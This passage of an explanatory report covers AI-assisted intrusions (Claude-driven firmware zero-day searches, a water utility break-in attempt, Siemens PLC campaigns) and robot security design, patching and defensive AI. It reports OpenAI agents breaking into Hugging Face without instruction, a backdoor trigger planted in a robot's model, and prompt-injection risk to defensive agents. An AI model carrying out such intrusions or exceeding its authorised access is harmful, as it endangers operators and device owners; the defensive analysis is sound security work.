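The attacker failed at almost anything harder than the simplest automated attacks. The attacker's notes record patched services, blocked connections and exploits that didn't fit the target's software. When a network was well protected, the attacker moved on to another. The attacker had little skill and was working in early 2026, so these failures don't show how the same person would do with a model like GPT-6 Astra, which builds and repairs its own tools.

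AI also wasn't the reason the attacker reached so many devices. The attacker averaged about 15 firewalls a day, far fewer than the Mirai botnet infected without AI. AI was more useful after the break-in, because every company's network is different.

Amazon learned all this because the attacker had left attack plans, victims' data and source code on a server that anyone could access. A more careful attacker might have hidden AI's role completely.

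### A water utility and Siemens controllers

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations. Gambit Security recovered many of the attacker's files and asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial security, to examine a break-in at a water utility in the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these files, mostly attack programs written by AI.

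After entering the utility's office network, the attacker told Claude to explore it. Claude identified a server linking the office network to industrial equipment as a valuable target, although the attacker had not previously shown interest in such equipment. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation, prepared lists of likely passwords and ran an automated guessing attack on the server's login page. The guesses failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control equipment.

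A single password stopped this attack, but Claude had supplied knowledge that the attacker seemed to lack. Dragos concludes that AI makes industrial equipment easier for intruders to notice but doesn't give them new ways to attack it. Dragos had not seen autonomous attacks on infrastructure in its investigations, and it warns against hype about them. This warning is fairly credible because Dragos sells industrial security and has little to gain from calming its customers.

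In August 2026, US agencies issued a more urgent warning about Siemens S7 controllers, a widely used family of PLCs. Greig (2026) reports in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that unidentified hackers were searching for controllers exposed to the internet. They used known flaws and had AI-written exploit scripts disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) adds that the hackers used AI to write scripts to run after a break-in.

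*Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the campaign as attacks. The agencies called it "an active threat" but described the hackers' activity as "reconnaissance and capability development", which fits preparation better than successful sabotage. People presumably chose the targets, but the agencies' warning gives little basis for judging how much of the work AI did.

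More governments reported AI-assisted break-ins later in the year. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports the country's first five confirmed attacks with AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure operators. In the United States, incidents involving AI hacking frameworks, ready-made software for running attacks with AI, affected government bodies and infrastructure operators, according to Industrial Cyber Brief's *CISA warns AI hacking frameworks are speeding up attacks* (2026). These tools target known flaws and weak settings. A break-in at an infrastructure company doesn't necessarily reach its machinery, as the Monterrey case shows.

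### Device firmware, cameras and car chargers

Anthropic's September 2026 report provides the best evidence that real attackers use AI to find unknown firmware flaws. A Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, used Claude to search the firmware of network and security appliances such as firewalls. The group decrypted and unpacked the firmware, then had agents read the decompiled code, suggest possible flaws, write exploits and test them on copies of the products. The agents revised each exploit until it worked, and they kept running while their operators were away.

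One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic doesn't say how many were real, but reports that the group built working exploits for several families of appliances. The same effort focused on a major security product, where the group found several unknown flaws and confirmed them in its own laboratory. This work was close to the highest degree of autonomy for finding flaws, though the group had already prepared the decryption tools and a collection of knowledge about flaws. Anthropic found no use of its strongest models in this work.

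CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the project as the work of two undergraduates, which probably understates the operators' skill. Anthropic says that two members of the group were students, one of whom had interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. The case shows that a small team with some training can set up such a search, but not that a beginner can.

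The group also tried to exploit the same kinds of appliance at several government organisations, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it succeeded. Operators themselves worked inside some victims' networks. All of those victims were in China, and some of the access came from weak or stolen passwords.

Google Threat Intelligence Group also found that a group linked to China asked Gemini to help look for flaws in TP-Link router firmware that an attacker could use without logging in. Another group, APT27, used Gemini to speed up work on a program that was probably meant to manage a network of relay devices, including routers, which hide where an attack comes from. In this real case, AI helped with the fourth step, commanding many devices, but only by helping to write the management program.

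Two more cases involve devices that attackers reached through online services. In the first, hackers whom Anthropic links to Russian espionage found missing access checks in camera streaming services, collected other users' tokens and gained access to live video. They also stole development software for a drone vision system and showed particular interest in military drone firmware. In the second, criminals broke into an energy company and claimed they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic reports this only as the criminals' claim and doesn't say that they changed the current.

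The table compares how far AI-assisted attackers got with different kinds of device.

| Devices | Way in | Furthest point reported |
|---|---|---|
| FortiGate firewalls | Weak passwords | Access to more than 600 devices |
| Water utility's industrial gateway | Password guessing | Stopped at the login page |
| Siemens PLCs | Known flaws | Reconnaissance and preparation |
| Network and security appliances | Zero-days found with AI | Working exploits, with attempts on government devices |
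| Streaming cameras | Missing checks in online services | Live video |
| Home car chargers | Break-in at the energy company | Claimed control of charging current |

Only the appliance case combines AI with unknown firmware flaws, and it provides evidence for the first three steps of an attack. The attackers in the firewall, camera and charger cases came closest to controlling many devices, and none of them needed a firmware exploit. The takeovers by human researchers showed the same pattern.

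People also made the main decisions in the criminal and espionage cases. Anthropic found that even in its most autonomous cases, people still chose targets, reviewed results and decided how to profit. It adds that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step. In July 2026, however, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, without any human telling them to attack.

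### No reported robot takeover by an AI agent

Three web searches on 6 December 2026 found no report of an AI agent maliciously taking over a robot. They could have missed a case covered only by a local news outlet or specialist forum, but a large attack would probably have appeared.

The searches mostly returned research. For example, *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes computer scientists who planted a hidden trigger in a robot's AI model. In a round-up published on 4 December, Modern Robotics & A.I. covers robot takeovers by researchers and judges the practical risk to most UK households to be small. Fortune describes an AI agent in control of a whole community's home cameras, but only as a hypothetical.

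Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* describes a malicious attack in which a hacker remotely made Ecovacs vacuum cleaners shout obscenities and racial slurs, but it doesn't mention any use of AI in the attack. Recorded Future considers a major incident involving AI-controlled robots almost certain within the next decade, such as a factory shutdown or an injury caused by a hijacked robot. That is plausible if robots become common in workplaces, but the forecast is a judgement rather than a calculation, and the company sells information about such threats.

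### What the lack of cases can show

One explanation is that attackers have had little reason to target robots. Most of the criminals in these cases wanted data to sell or a way to demand payment, and customer records are far more useful for that than a robot vacuum. Botnet operators make money from cheap devices, but an always-connected TV box is as useful to them as a robot. The motive may grow as factories come to depend on robots, because attackers could then demand payment to let production restart. Spies already have a motive, as the theft of drone software shows.

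Victims may also fail to notice an attack. A robot can carry on cleaning or walking as usual while it sends video to a stranger, and few owners could inspect its software. Even large organisations have this problem with other devices. Google reports that some espionage groups concentrated on security appliances and similar equipment to keep long-term access to their targets.

Investigators who find an attack may not be able to tell that AI was involved. An exploit does the same thing whether a person or a model wrote it, and an attacker can delete the comments that gave Google its clues. Model providers have better evidence, but only about their own users. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It would probably have publicised any robot takeover it found, since it chose its most notable and novel cases for its September report.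 But it couldn't have seen an attacker who ran an openly available model on their own computers.

Because of these gaps, a lack of reports is weak evidence against quiet break-ins. Suppose, for illustration, that victims notice 30% of quiet AI attacks on robots, experts examine the robot in 30% of those, and they recognise the use of AI in 30% of the robots they examine. Only 2.7% of the attacks would then become known as AI attacks. If ten had happened, there would be a 76% chance (0.973¹⁰) that none had become known.

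The lack of reports is much stronger evidence against a large physical attack. If thousands of robots fell over or stopped working at the same time, their owners would notice immediately, even if nobody could prove that AI was responsible.

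## Design features that keep a flaw from becoming control of a robot

Makers can design a robot so that a flaw in one program does not give an attacker control of the motors. In such a robot, an outsider has to get through the network, the login, the program's own protections and the checks on new firmware before reaching the electronics that move and stop the machine. The lack of reported AI takeovers is little evidence of how well robots resist an attack.

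### Network separation and closed ports

An attacker can't use a flaw in a service they can't reach. Programs accept network messages through numbered entry points called ports. Makers can close the ports a robot doesn't need, and owners can keep robots on a separate network behind a firewall.

Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) describes a flaw in the company's robot arms, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The flaw let an attacker run operating-system commands without logging in, but only if the owner had turned on a particular service and the attacker could reach its port. The company released a fix and told customers who couldn't install it at once to turn the service off, allow access only from trusted computers and put the robots behind a firewall.

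This separation is often weaker in practice. In SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*, Vera Mens of the security company Claroty, who found the flaw, says that the networks these robots use are "often flat and lack proper segmentation". On a flat network every machine can contact every other, so an attacker who hacks one computer could then reach a whole fleet of robots. The Zero Energy tests showed that AI agents have become good at moving through networks, so separation probably delays an attacker less than it used to.

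INCIBE's *CVE-2020-10265* (2020) had already recorded that the same service required no login, although it could start and stop programs and reset the robot's safety system. Attackers still didn't need a login to exploit the service six years later.

Some home robots can connect without going through the owner's router. The Hookii mower had a mobile modem that worked without the owner's Wi-Fi, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found no documented way for the owner to turn it off. Bluetooth also bypasses the router, but only for someone nearby.

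### Device credentials and ownership checks

A cloud backend should check who sent each command and whether that sender may control that particular robot. For the first check, the maker can give every robot its own secret key, so that an attacker who copies one robot's key learns nothing about the others. For the second, the server needs a record of which accounts own which robots and must check it for every command.

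A fleet needs both a separate login for each robot and a server that limits each login to its own robot. Hookii's mowers all shared one login, and the Shark and DJI servers didn't check which robot a login belonged to. With both protections in place, an attacker who extracts the key from one robot controls only that robot, and would have to extract another key for each additional robot.

The key must also be hard to guess or look up. Anyone nearby could work out a Hypershell exoskeleton's device ID from the address its Bluetooth radio broadcast, and the cloud service gave the owner's details to anyone with that ID. The app's "pairing secret" was a motor version value that the server sent to any logged-in user.

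Unitree's ownership check blocked the demonstrated UniBLEed Bluetooth chain while the memory error was still in the robots' firmware, which is the best evidence that such checks work. But they can't protect a fleet from someone who controls the server. Hookii's message server accepted a default administrator login, which would have let an attacker bypass any ownership rule.

### Memory-safe code and exploit mitigations

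Exploit mitigations leave a memory error in place but make it harder for an attacker to use. One stores data at unpredictable addresses. Another, the stack canary, places a secret value next to a block of memory. Data that overflows the block usually changes this value, and the program stops before the attacker's code can run. Other mitigations prevent the processor from running data as code.

*How Memory-Safe is IoT?* (2024) concludes that the older mitigations help but are not enough, and examines three stronger options:

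- Rust is a programming language whose compiler rejects most code that could cause a memory error.
- ARM's memory tagging labels blocks of memory, and the processor blocks access by any part of a program that has the wrong label.
- CHERI is a processor design in which each reference to memory carries limits that the hardware enforces.

All three have costs. Makers would have to rewrite old code in Rust, and the other two need suitable chips.

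Many devices lack even the older protections. A 2019 study of firmware from makers such as Asus, D-Link and Linksys, which Schneier summarises in *Measuring the Security of IoT Devices*, found that updates were on average more likely to remove protections than to add them, and that no maker showed a positive trend over 15 years. *Unveiling IoT Security in Reality* examined 3,692 different firmware images for microcontrollers, the small chips that often drive motors and read sensors, and found that protections were rare there too. Neither study was about robots, but robots use similar parts.

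Mitigations mainly increase the time and skill an attacker needs, but AI is reducing both, as Claude Mythos Preview's results on the Firefox test showed. Memory-safe code should hold up better because it removes the memory error altogether.

Neither approach would have prevented most of the known robot takeovers. Of the eight compared earlier, only UniBLEed's Bluetooth route relied on a memory error. UniPwn and the Universal Robots flaw came from running outside text as a command, a mistake programmers can also make in Rust.

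### Signed updates and secure boot

An attacker who can install their own firmware gets full control of the device, so a robot needs a way to recognise its maker's firmware. A signed update works as follows:

1. The maker runs the new firmware through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short value. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash completely, and there is no known practical way to make a different file with the same hash.
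2. The maker combines the hash with a private key, which it keeps secret, to produce a signature.
3. The robot downloads the firmware and the signature, and calculates the firmware's hash for itself.
4. The robot uses the maker's public key to check that the signature fits this hash. The public key can check signatures but can't create them.
5. The robot installs the firmware only if the signature fits.

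The public key has to be fixed in the device, for example in memory that the factory can write only once. Otherwise an attacker could replace it with their own key and sign anything.

The Hypershell exoskeleton's updates were protected only by a checksum, a short number calculated from the file. The 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so it would miss random damage to a file only about once in 65,536 times. But calculating it requires no secret, so an attacker can alter the firmware, calculate the new checksum and send both. A hash without a signature has the same weakness if the attacker can replace the hash too.

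The HOBOT window cleaner protected its Bluetooth commands with a single check byte. It also accepted exact copies of earlier commands, so an attacker could record a command and send it again without understanding it.

Secure boot repeats the signature check whenever the device starts. Permanent code in the chip checks the first program, which checks the next, and so on up to the operating system. Binarly (2025) calls this the chain of trust. Without secure boot, an attacker with root access could alter the stored firmware after the update check, and the changes would survive a restart.

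A valid signature shows who made the firmware but not whether it contains flaws. UniPwn would still work on a robot with secure boot, because it makes a genuine program run the attacker's command. A restart might remove the intruder, but they could attack again. Old firmware with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the robot must block downgrades to earlier versions. In EDK II, the faulty code ran before Secure Boot could take effect.

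The update process can have flaws of its own. In *Empowering IoT Firmware Secure Update with Customization Rights*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied updates on 200 Linux-based devices from 23 makers and found five previously undocumented flaws. These arose from customisation, in which users change individual modules. Most protections cover only the complete firmware image. Robots that let owners add programs could have the same problem.

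Signing firmware does not protect a device against the maker or anyone who steals the maker's private key. If the manufacturer of the XCPE boxes had signed its firmware, the signature would have covered the malware too.

### Separate motor control

An attacker with root access to the main computer may still have to get past the controllers that drive the motors. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, warns that a hacked controller can cause abnormal movements while the robot's higher-level program appears normal. One defence it lists is a safety filter just before the motors. This filter can reject any command that would exceed a limit on speed, force or position, whoever sent it.

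Putting the motor controller on its own chip adds little protection if it executes every command from the main computer. The Hypershell has two separate motor controllers, but they would protect the wearer only if they rejected dangerous settings sent over the device's open Bluetooth connection. The CAI study reports no test of whether they do.

The limits also have to be ones an attacker can't change. *An experimental security analysis of an industrial robot controller* (Colyer, 2017) describes a robot that kept several safety limits in a configuration file that an attacker could edit. The attacker could also change the operator's screen to hide the robot's real state. IOActive's *Exploiting industrial collaborative robots* describes a chain of flaws that let an attacker remotely change the safety settings of three Universal Robots models.

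Universal Robots put the safety logic of one of these models, the UR3, on a separate microcontroller. Mayoral-Vilches's doctoral thesis, *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025), describes a teardown of the robot and judges the chip unsuitable for safety-critical work, although the chip's datasheet lists motor control among its uses. This criticism concerns the choice of chip and does not show that the separation failed.

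*Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, suggests comparing checksums of the safety settings between inspections. That should catch a technician's careless change, but an attacker who controls the software that displays the checksum could make it show the old value.

### Whether a hacked computer can override a stop

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the main international safety standard for the design of industrial robots, covers three kinds of stop (ISO, 2025). A person triggers an emergency stop. A protective stop guards people against a hazard, typically when a sensor detects someone too close. A normal stop ends ordinary work without problems such as dropping the load. IBF Solutions, which sells machine-safety software, says the normal stop should also discourage people from misusing the emergency stop.

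An older manual from the robot maker ABB gives the standard definition of an emergency stop: it overrides all other robot controls and removes power from the motors. CrossCo's *Universal Robots Top 10 Frequently Asked Questions* explains the three permitted ways of stopping:

| Stop category | What happens to motor power | Allowed as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut immediately | Yes |
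| 1 | Kept on for braking, then cut | Yes |
| 2 | Left on | No |

The difference matters in an attack, because a motor that still has power could start again on a hacked computer's command.

The Robot Report notes that the new standard requires hard-wired emergency stop buttons on both classes of robot. In the simplest design, pressing the button opens an electrical circuit, which makes switches cut power to the motors. The stop signal doesn't pass through the main computer, so an attacker with root access there can't block it.

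A stop that depends on programmable parts is less certain to work. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) describes an attack on a mobile robot that carries goods in factories. Laser scanners detected obstacles, and a separate safety PLC (programmable logic controller) cut power to the motors if an obstacle came too close. But the robot's Wi-Fi had a default password and gave access to the internal network that the PLC was on. An attacker could download the safety program, change it and upload it again. The robot then still detected obstacles but no longer stopped for them, and similar changes could disable the emergency stop. The manufacturer has since fixed the problem.

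Physical limits are harder to defeat. Software can't override a metal block that restricts an arm's range or make a weak motor stronger. OSHA's manual limits a robot to 250 mm per second while a worker is programming it from within its reach. At that speed, an arm has one sixty-fourth of the kinetic energy it would have at 2 metres per second. But a speed limit enforced by software protects people only while an attacker can't change it.

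Emergency stops also require someone to notice the danger and reach the button, so they are little help if thousands of robots misbehave at once. An attacker may also trigger the stop. *To Make a Robot Secure* (Bonaci, Herron and colleagues, 2015) reports that a single network message was enough to abuse the emergency stop of the Raven II, a remotely operated surgical robot.

### Walking robots and consumer robots

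Cutting the power is a poor way to stop a walking robot because the robot could fall. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) warns of this risk for a robot dog on stairs or a narrow ledge, and notes that the robot may have less than a second to reach a stable position after it detects an attack. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that a heavy humanoid's fall could be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the shutdown.

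A category 1 stop could let a humanoid kneel before its power goes off. But the program that makes it kneel must run where the attacker can't alter it, with its own access to balance sensors and motors. Such a system is much harder to build than a button that opens a circuit.

Existing safety standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks don't cover the hazards of self-balancing robots, according to a proposal hosted by BSI, the British standards body. ISO's standard for self-balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, is still a committee draft.

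ISO 10218-1 also excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can approach, according to ISO's description of its scope. Someone who buys a mower, an exoskeleton or a humanoid for the home therefore can't assume it has the protections of a factory arm. These machines can do much more harm than a robot vacuum, which is light and weak enough that it hardly needs a hard-wired stop.

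The European Union's Machinery Regulation is broader and includes rules for machines that non-professionals operate. It requires emergency stops to be available at all times, as a backup to other protections, but exempts machines on which they would not reduce the risk. Where the circumstances and risks call for it, control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts". The rules apply to machines sold from 20 January 2027.

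IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* describes EN 50742, a draft European standard that would put these duties into practice. Its measures include closing unneeded ports, protecting safety limits with a login, using secure boot, and switching to a safe state when safety data shows signs of tampering. The standard was in its final vote in October 2026 and won't apply to machines installed before its publication.

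### Detecting odd behaviour across a fleet

A maker, unlike an owner, can compare thousands of robots at once, which should make some attacks easy to spot. An ordinary customer has no reason to read messages from 7,000 vacuums, so a cap on robots per account would probably have exposed the Romo fault quickly. Hookii's server let an unidentified outside client stay connected for weeks.

Trying to detect subtler changes in behaviour produces many false alarms. Suppose a maker checks 100,000 robots every hour, and its detector raises a false alarm once in 1,000 checks, or about 2,400 times a day. If ten robots were hacked that day and the detector caught them all, only about one alarm in 240 would be real. Looking for the same change in many robots at once helps, but an ordinary software update can also make a whole fleet behave differently overnight.

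Detection may also come too late, since an order to fall over takes effect within a second. A limit on commands works faster. If the cloud backend could send an unusual order to no more than 1% of robots in an hour, an attacker with access to all 100,000 could disable only 1,000 in the first hour, which would give staff time to react. The limit would not affect an attacker who used a separate command channel.

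### Variety as protection

Different robots run different firmware, so an exploit for one model usually fails on another, which can stop a worm. The outbreak in the earlier example, which doubled with each generation, would die out if only one in four nearby robots were the same model.

Variety among devices does less to stop an attacker who can adapt the exploit. The final stage of Forescout's PLC work cost roughly $536 in AI model usage. At that rate, adapting an exploit to fifty device models would cost about $27,000, plus the price of the devices and the experts' time. Stronger AI models would probably need less help from experts.

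Colyer notes that makers often use the same controller in different robots. UniPwn worked on four Unitree models, and the CODESYS flaw affected 26 products. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) warns that a technique found by one agent may work across a family of devices.

A cloud platform shared by several makers can remove even more of the protection. HOBOT's window cleaner uses one called Gizwits. When CAI used HOBOT's credentials there, the platform once returned the technical description of another company's air conditioner, including seven settings that an app could change. The researchers couldn't repeat this and didn't control the air conditioner, but a reliable fault of this kind could expose devices from many makers at once.

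Variety between makers does not protect a fleet whose robots all come from one maker. A warehouse could buy from two makers so that one flaw would stop only half its robots, but it would then have two sets of flaws to patch.

### The case for defensive AI on robots

Alias Robotics argues that AI attacks will be too fast for human defenders. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches calls defensive AI at least as capable as the attacking AI "the only viable defense". It would learn how each robot normally behaves, watch its sensors, programs and network traffic, and isolate hacked parts without waiting for a person. The CAI study adds that defensive AI should write and install its own fixes, and that robots should warn each other about attacks.

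The company has tested its own product, the Robot Immune System, against an attacking agent. According to *Certifying Ghosts*, the attacker achieved 79% of its objectives on an undefended Unitree G1 and 14% on a defended one. On the Hookii mower, the attacker's success rate was 75% without the defense and 8% with it. The attacker never gained root access or control of safety functions on a defended robot.

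These are large improvements, but they don't show how much the AI contributed. The product combines an AI agent with a firewall and other conventional protections, and it was compared with robots that had none of these. On the mower, the defender closed the debugging service that gave anyone root access, which Hookii could have done before selling it. The account of the tests doesn't give the number of runs and describes the defender's response times as "illustrative". It also attributes all 38 flaws from the CAI study to the mower, which had only nine of them.

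Mayoral-Vilches also cites 23 contests between attacking and defending agents. The defenders patched 54.3% of the flaws, while the attackers got in through 28.3%. The defenders' lead was no longer statistically significant when they also had to keep services running and prevent every intrusion. Mayoral-Vilches reads this as a balance between attack and defence, but 23 contests may be too few to show a difference.

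One objection to using a defensive agent is its cost. A capable defender, like an attacking agent, would have to run outside a robot vacuum, so an attacker could disable the defender by cutting the connection. Mayoral-Vilches reports good results from a smaller model that a company can run on its own computers. That could suit a factory, but few households would run a server to protect a robot vacuum.

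False alarms matter more on a robot than on an office computer. Stopping a vacuum by mistake is harmless, but stopping a humanoid on a staircase can cause harm. Mayoral-Vilches's earlier proposal included counterattacks, which could hit an innocent person's machine after a false alarm.

The defender is also a new target for attackers. It needs extensive access, and it reads data that an attacker can influence and that might contain hidden instructions. In the G1 case, the defender's response included changing encryption keys shared by the whole fleet. An attacker who took over an agent with that power might lock every owner out. Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges the added attack surface and the cost, and says that people must supervise the agent.

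A signature check rejects forged firmware no matter how fast the attacker works, and SharkNinja protected its vacuums by changing its servers, so calling defensive AI "the only viable defense" is too strong. Defensive AI makes most sense for robots whose owners can't get the design fixed, such as those whose maker refuses vulnerability reports. Makers could also use an agent like CAI to test robots before selling them, which adds nothing to the robot for an attacker to exploit.

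### Barriers that skill alone does not overcome

AI can give an attacker knowledge, patience and the ability to write exploits. Barriers that an attacker can overcome with these alone will weaken as AI models improve. Such barriers include undocumented commands, unfamiliar chips, differences between robot models and most exploit mitigations.

To pass a signature check, firmware must be signed with a private key. Breaking a typical modern signature scheme with the best publicly known methods on ordinary computers takes roughly 2¹²⁸ operations, which would take a million computers, each performing a trillion operations a second, about ten trillion years. Unless someone finds a mathematical shortcut, a skilled attacker would do better to steal the key or look for a mistake in the code that checks signatures.

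If a robot checks ownership, an attacker has to steal the owner's credentials or break into the maker's servers. Someone has to go to the robot and alter it to defeat a hard-wired stop or a mechanical limit. If the maker leaves out the mobile modem, an attacker can't send the robot commands over the mobile network.

Makers can still build these barriers badly, and an agent can search for the mistakes, as the factory robot with the default Wi-Fi password illustrates. But the code that checks a signature or an owner is far smaller than a robot's whole firmware, so experts or AI can examine it much more thoroughly.

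For cheap home robots, the ownership check probably offers the most protection for its cost, because it doesn't require updating the robots. It does not stop a stranger within Bluetooth range. To guard against that, each robot needs its own secret key, and a robot strong enough to hurt someone also needs limits that its main computer can't change.

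## How fast flaws are fixed, and who can use the strongest models

Many robots lack these protections, so their owners depend on the maker to fix a flaw before an attacker uses it. AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws faster, but it does much less to get fixes onto machines that people already own. In response, AI companies have limited who can use their strongest models, and governments have made manufacturers responsible for basic security.

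### From report to repaired robot

A robot stays exposed until its maker produces a fix and the fix reaches it. SharkNinja took 141 days to produce its fix and DJI took weeks, though both only had to change their servers. Unitree had to change its robots' firmware to stop UniPwn, and still hadn't done so 146 days after the researchers first contacted it. These few cases suggest that the maker's priorities matter at least as much as the kind of fix, because adding a check to a server shouldn't take five months. The public robot database has confirmed fixes for just under half of its robot records.

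Unlike a cloud fix, a firmware fix has to be installed on each robot separately, and the robot must be switched on, charged and online. Some owners also have to approve the update. The reports on these robots don't include data on how quickly owners installed updates. Suppose half of the remaining unpatched robots install the update every 30 days. An eighth of the fleet would still be exposed after 90 days. If each hacked robot would infect two others in an unpatched fleet, the worm could keep growing for about 30 days. If each would infect ten, it could keep growing for about 100. In real fleets, patching probably slows further towards the end, because some robots sit unused and some owners turn updates off.

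Shared components add another delay. The EDK II fix, for example, took about four weeks to get from the shared code into HPE's server updates. Sometimes the robot's maker never hears about the flaw. Between 2020 and 2021, Forescout's Project Memoria examined 15 TCP/IP stacks, the programs that let devices communicate over a network, and found flaws in all but one. SecurityWeek reports that some developers had fixed flaws without assigning them CVE numbers, so device makers and their customers didn't know they needed the fix. According to Forescout's *Project Memoria lookback report*, this "silent patching" left millions of devices vulnerable for a long time, while other people kept rediscovering the same flaws.

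AI probably makes silent patching (fixing a flaw without announcing it) more dangerous. In the FrontierCyber tests, GPT-5.6 Sol found a correction in public source code and had a working exploit chain about four hours later. An attacker's agent could watch for such corrections continuously, while a robot maker that relies on announcements wouldn't know it needed the fix.

### Forescout's search on a small budget

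In November 2026, Forescout published a new study of TCP/IP stacks, this time using generally available Claude models. *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the researchers examined ten stacks, seven of which they had studied before. They had no source code for some of the software.

The researchers used records of their earlier work to write 32 rules describing common mistakes, such as copying more data than a block of memory can hold. Conventional scanners applied these rules to the code. AI agents then judged whether an attacker could reach each suspicious passage. Finally, the system tried to run the software and trigger the flaw, and the researchers could guide it.

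The scan produced 312 separate candidate flaws, and testing and review confirmed 99 of them. Of the confirmed flaws, 66 were previously unknown, and the researchers rated about half of these as high or critical severity. Siemens has since identified affected controllers in three of its building-automation product lines.

Using the models cost between $1,200 and $2,300 in total, or roughly $18 to $35 per new flaw. Geller reports in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (2026) that the work took about 90 hours, compared with an estimated nine months without AI. That comparison overstates the time AI saved, because the 90 hours exclude building the system, and the slower project supplied the rules and covered more stacks. The low cost is harder to dismiss, since anyone who already had such a system could repeat the search for about the same amount.

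Automated analysis took about 10 of the 90 hours. Validating the findings took the other 80, even though specialists did it. An attacker could stop after validating one usable flaw.

The study didn't test robots. Robots that run Linux normally use the networking code in the Linux kernel, so these flaws are more likely to affect the smaller chips in a robot or the factory controllers around it.

### Devices that nobody will patch

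Some of the flaws Forescout found are in discontinued devices with no vendor left to fix them, so the flaws will last as long as the devices do. This problem will probably become common with home robots, because many come from young companies and a robot can keep working after its maker has closed. A robot that depends on its maker's cloud backend may at least become unreachable from the internet when the company shuts down its servers, but a nearby attacker could still use Bluetooth or the local network.

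Owners can try to keep attackers away from a device they can't repair. *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities* (Lee, 2026) recommends separating networks, watching traffic closely and using firewalls that block known attacks. Lee's employer, Cisco, sells this equipment, but the advice is sensible for a factory or hospital. Few households could follow it. Their main protection is the home router, which can have unpatched flaws too. *Unpatched Broadcom Wi-Fi Flaw Lets Attackers in Range Run Code as Root* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a flaw, still unpatched in October, that lets someone nearby take full control of affected routers without the Wi-Fi password. From a hacked router, an attacker could reach services on a robot that are open to anyone on the same network.

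### Whether maintainers can keep up

Software maintainers have to read each flaw report, decide whether it is real, and then write, test and release a fix. AI has made these reports much easier to produce. Otto (2026), in *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, describes how a journalist with no coding experience found a flaw in six hours with two free AI models. The flaw, in a WordPress plugin with more than 40,000 active installations, could let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes. A third party confirmed it within 24 hours.

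This is better evidence than the CAI study that beginners can find flaws, because Otto really was a beginner. But the plugin's source code was public, and the journalist could install the plugin on a laptop. A beginner with a robot would first have to extract its firmware and find a safe way to test it.

Otto also mentions a talk in which Michael Aiello, a security executive at OpenAI, described worthless AI-written reports overwhelming open-source maintainers. That is one person's account, but Forescout's figures suggest how the problem arises. If someone had sent maintainers all 312 candidates without testing them, and each took an hour to check, one maintainer working full-time would need nearly eight weeks to check them all. About two-thirds of that time would be spent on reports that testing did not confirm.

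Good reports also create work. Shao puts the number of previously unknown flaws among GPT-6 Cyber's 948 Linux exploits at 588, a little below the estimate of 630 given earlier. OpenAI's process also produced patches, which should help a lot, but someone still has to check that each patch doesn't break anything. A bad patch on a robot could make it fall or ignore an obstacle. Linux has thousands of contributors and large companies behind it, while a small robot maker may have a few firmware engineers who are already busy with the next robot. EDK II's networking package had no designated maintainer.

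### Whether faster searching favours defence or attack

One forecast is that defenders will benefit because they can search for flaws first. A maker has the source code, the hardware and the right to test them, and can look for flaws before selling any robots. Once the maker has fixed a flaw on every robot, attackers can no longer use it. Defenders may also get stronger models before attackers do, and some get them at a discount. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page, for example, advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders.

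The opposite forecast is that attackers will gain because repair is slow. They need only one flaw that works, and they can learn from every published fix where to look on devices that haven't installed it. They could also easily find a flaw that the maker's earlier search missed, since MacDonald and colleagues' repeated searches of the same Caliptra firmware kept turning up different issues.

Both forecasts can be right for different devices. Suppose a maker finds a flaw 180 days before attackers do, and attackers then use it against every robot still unpatched. The table shows how much of the fleet would be exposed on the day attackers find the flaw. The 141-day delay is SharkNinja's, and the other numbers are illustrative.

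| Kind of repair | Fix ready after | Half of the remaining robots update every | Fleet still exposed on day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud fix | 141 days | All protected at once | 0% |
| Firmware, automatic updates | 141 days | 7 days | 2% |
| Firmware, owners install it | 141 days | 60 days | 64% |
| Firmware, owners install it | 30 days | 60 days | 18% |
| Discontinued robot | Never | Never | 100% |

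Automatic updates make a bigger difference than faster fixes, but someone who took over the maker's update system could use it to reach the whole fleet. Signing updates limits that danger as long as the maker keeps its signing key safe.

The calculation assumes that the maker looked for the flaw. Hypershell was refusing vulnerability reports in 2026, and Hookii sold mowers with a shared login that a short test would have revealed. AI will probably help defenders more than attackers when a well-run company controls its own updates, but it will probably help attackers more when robots are cheap or abandoned, because nobody is using the defenders' advantages.

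### Vetted access to the strongest models

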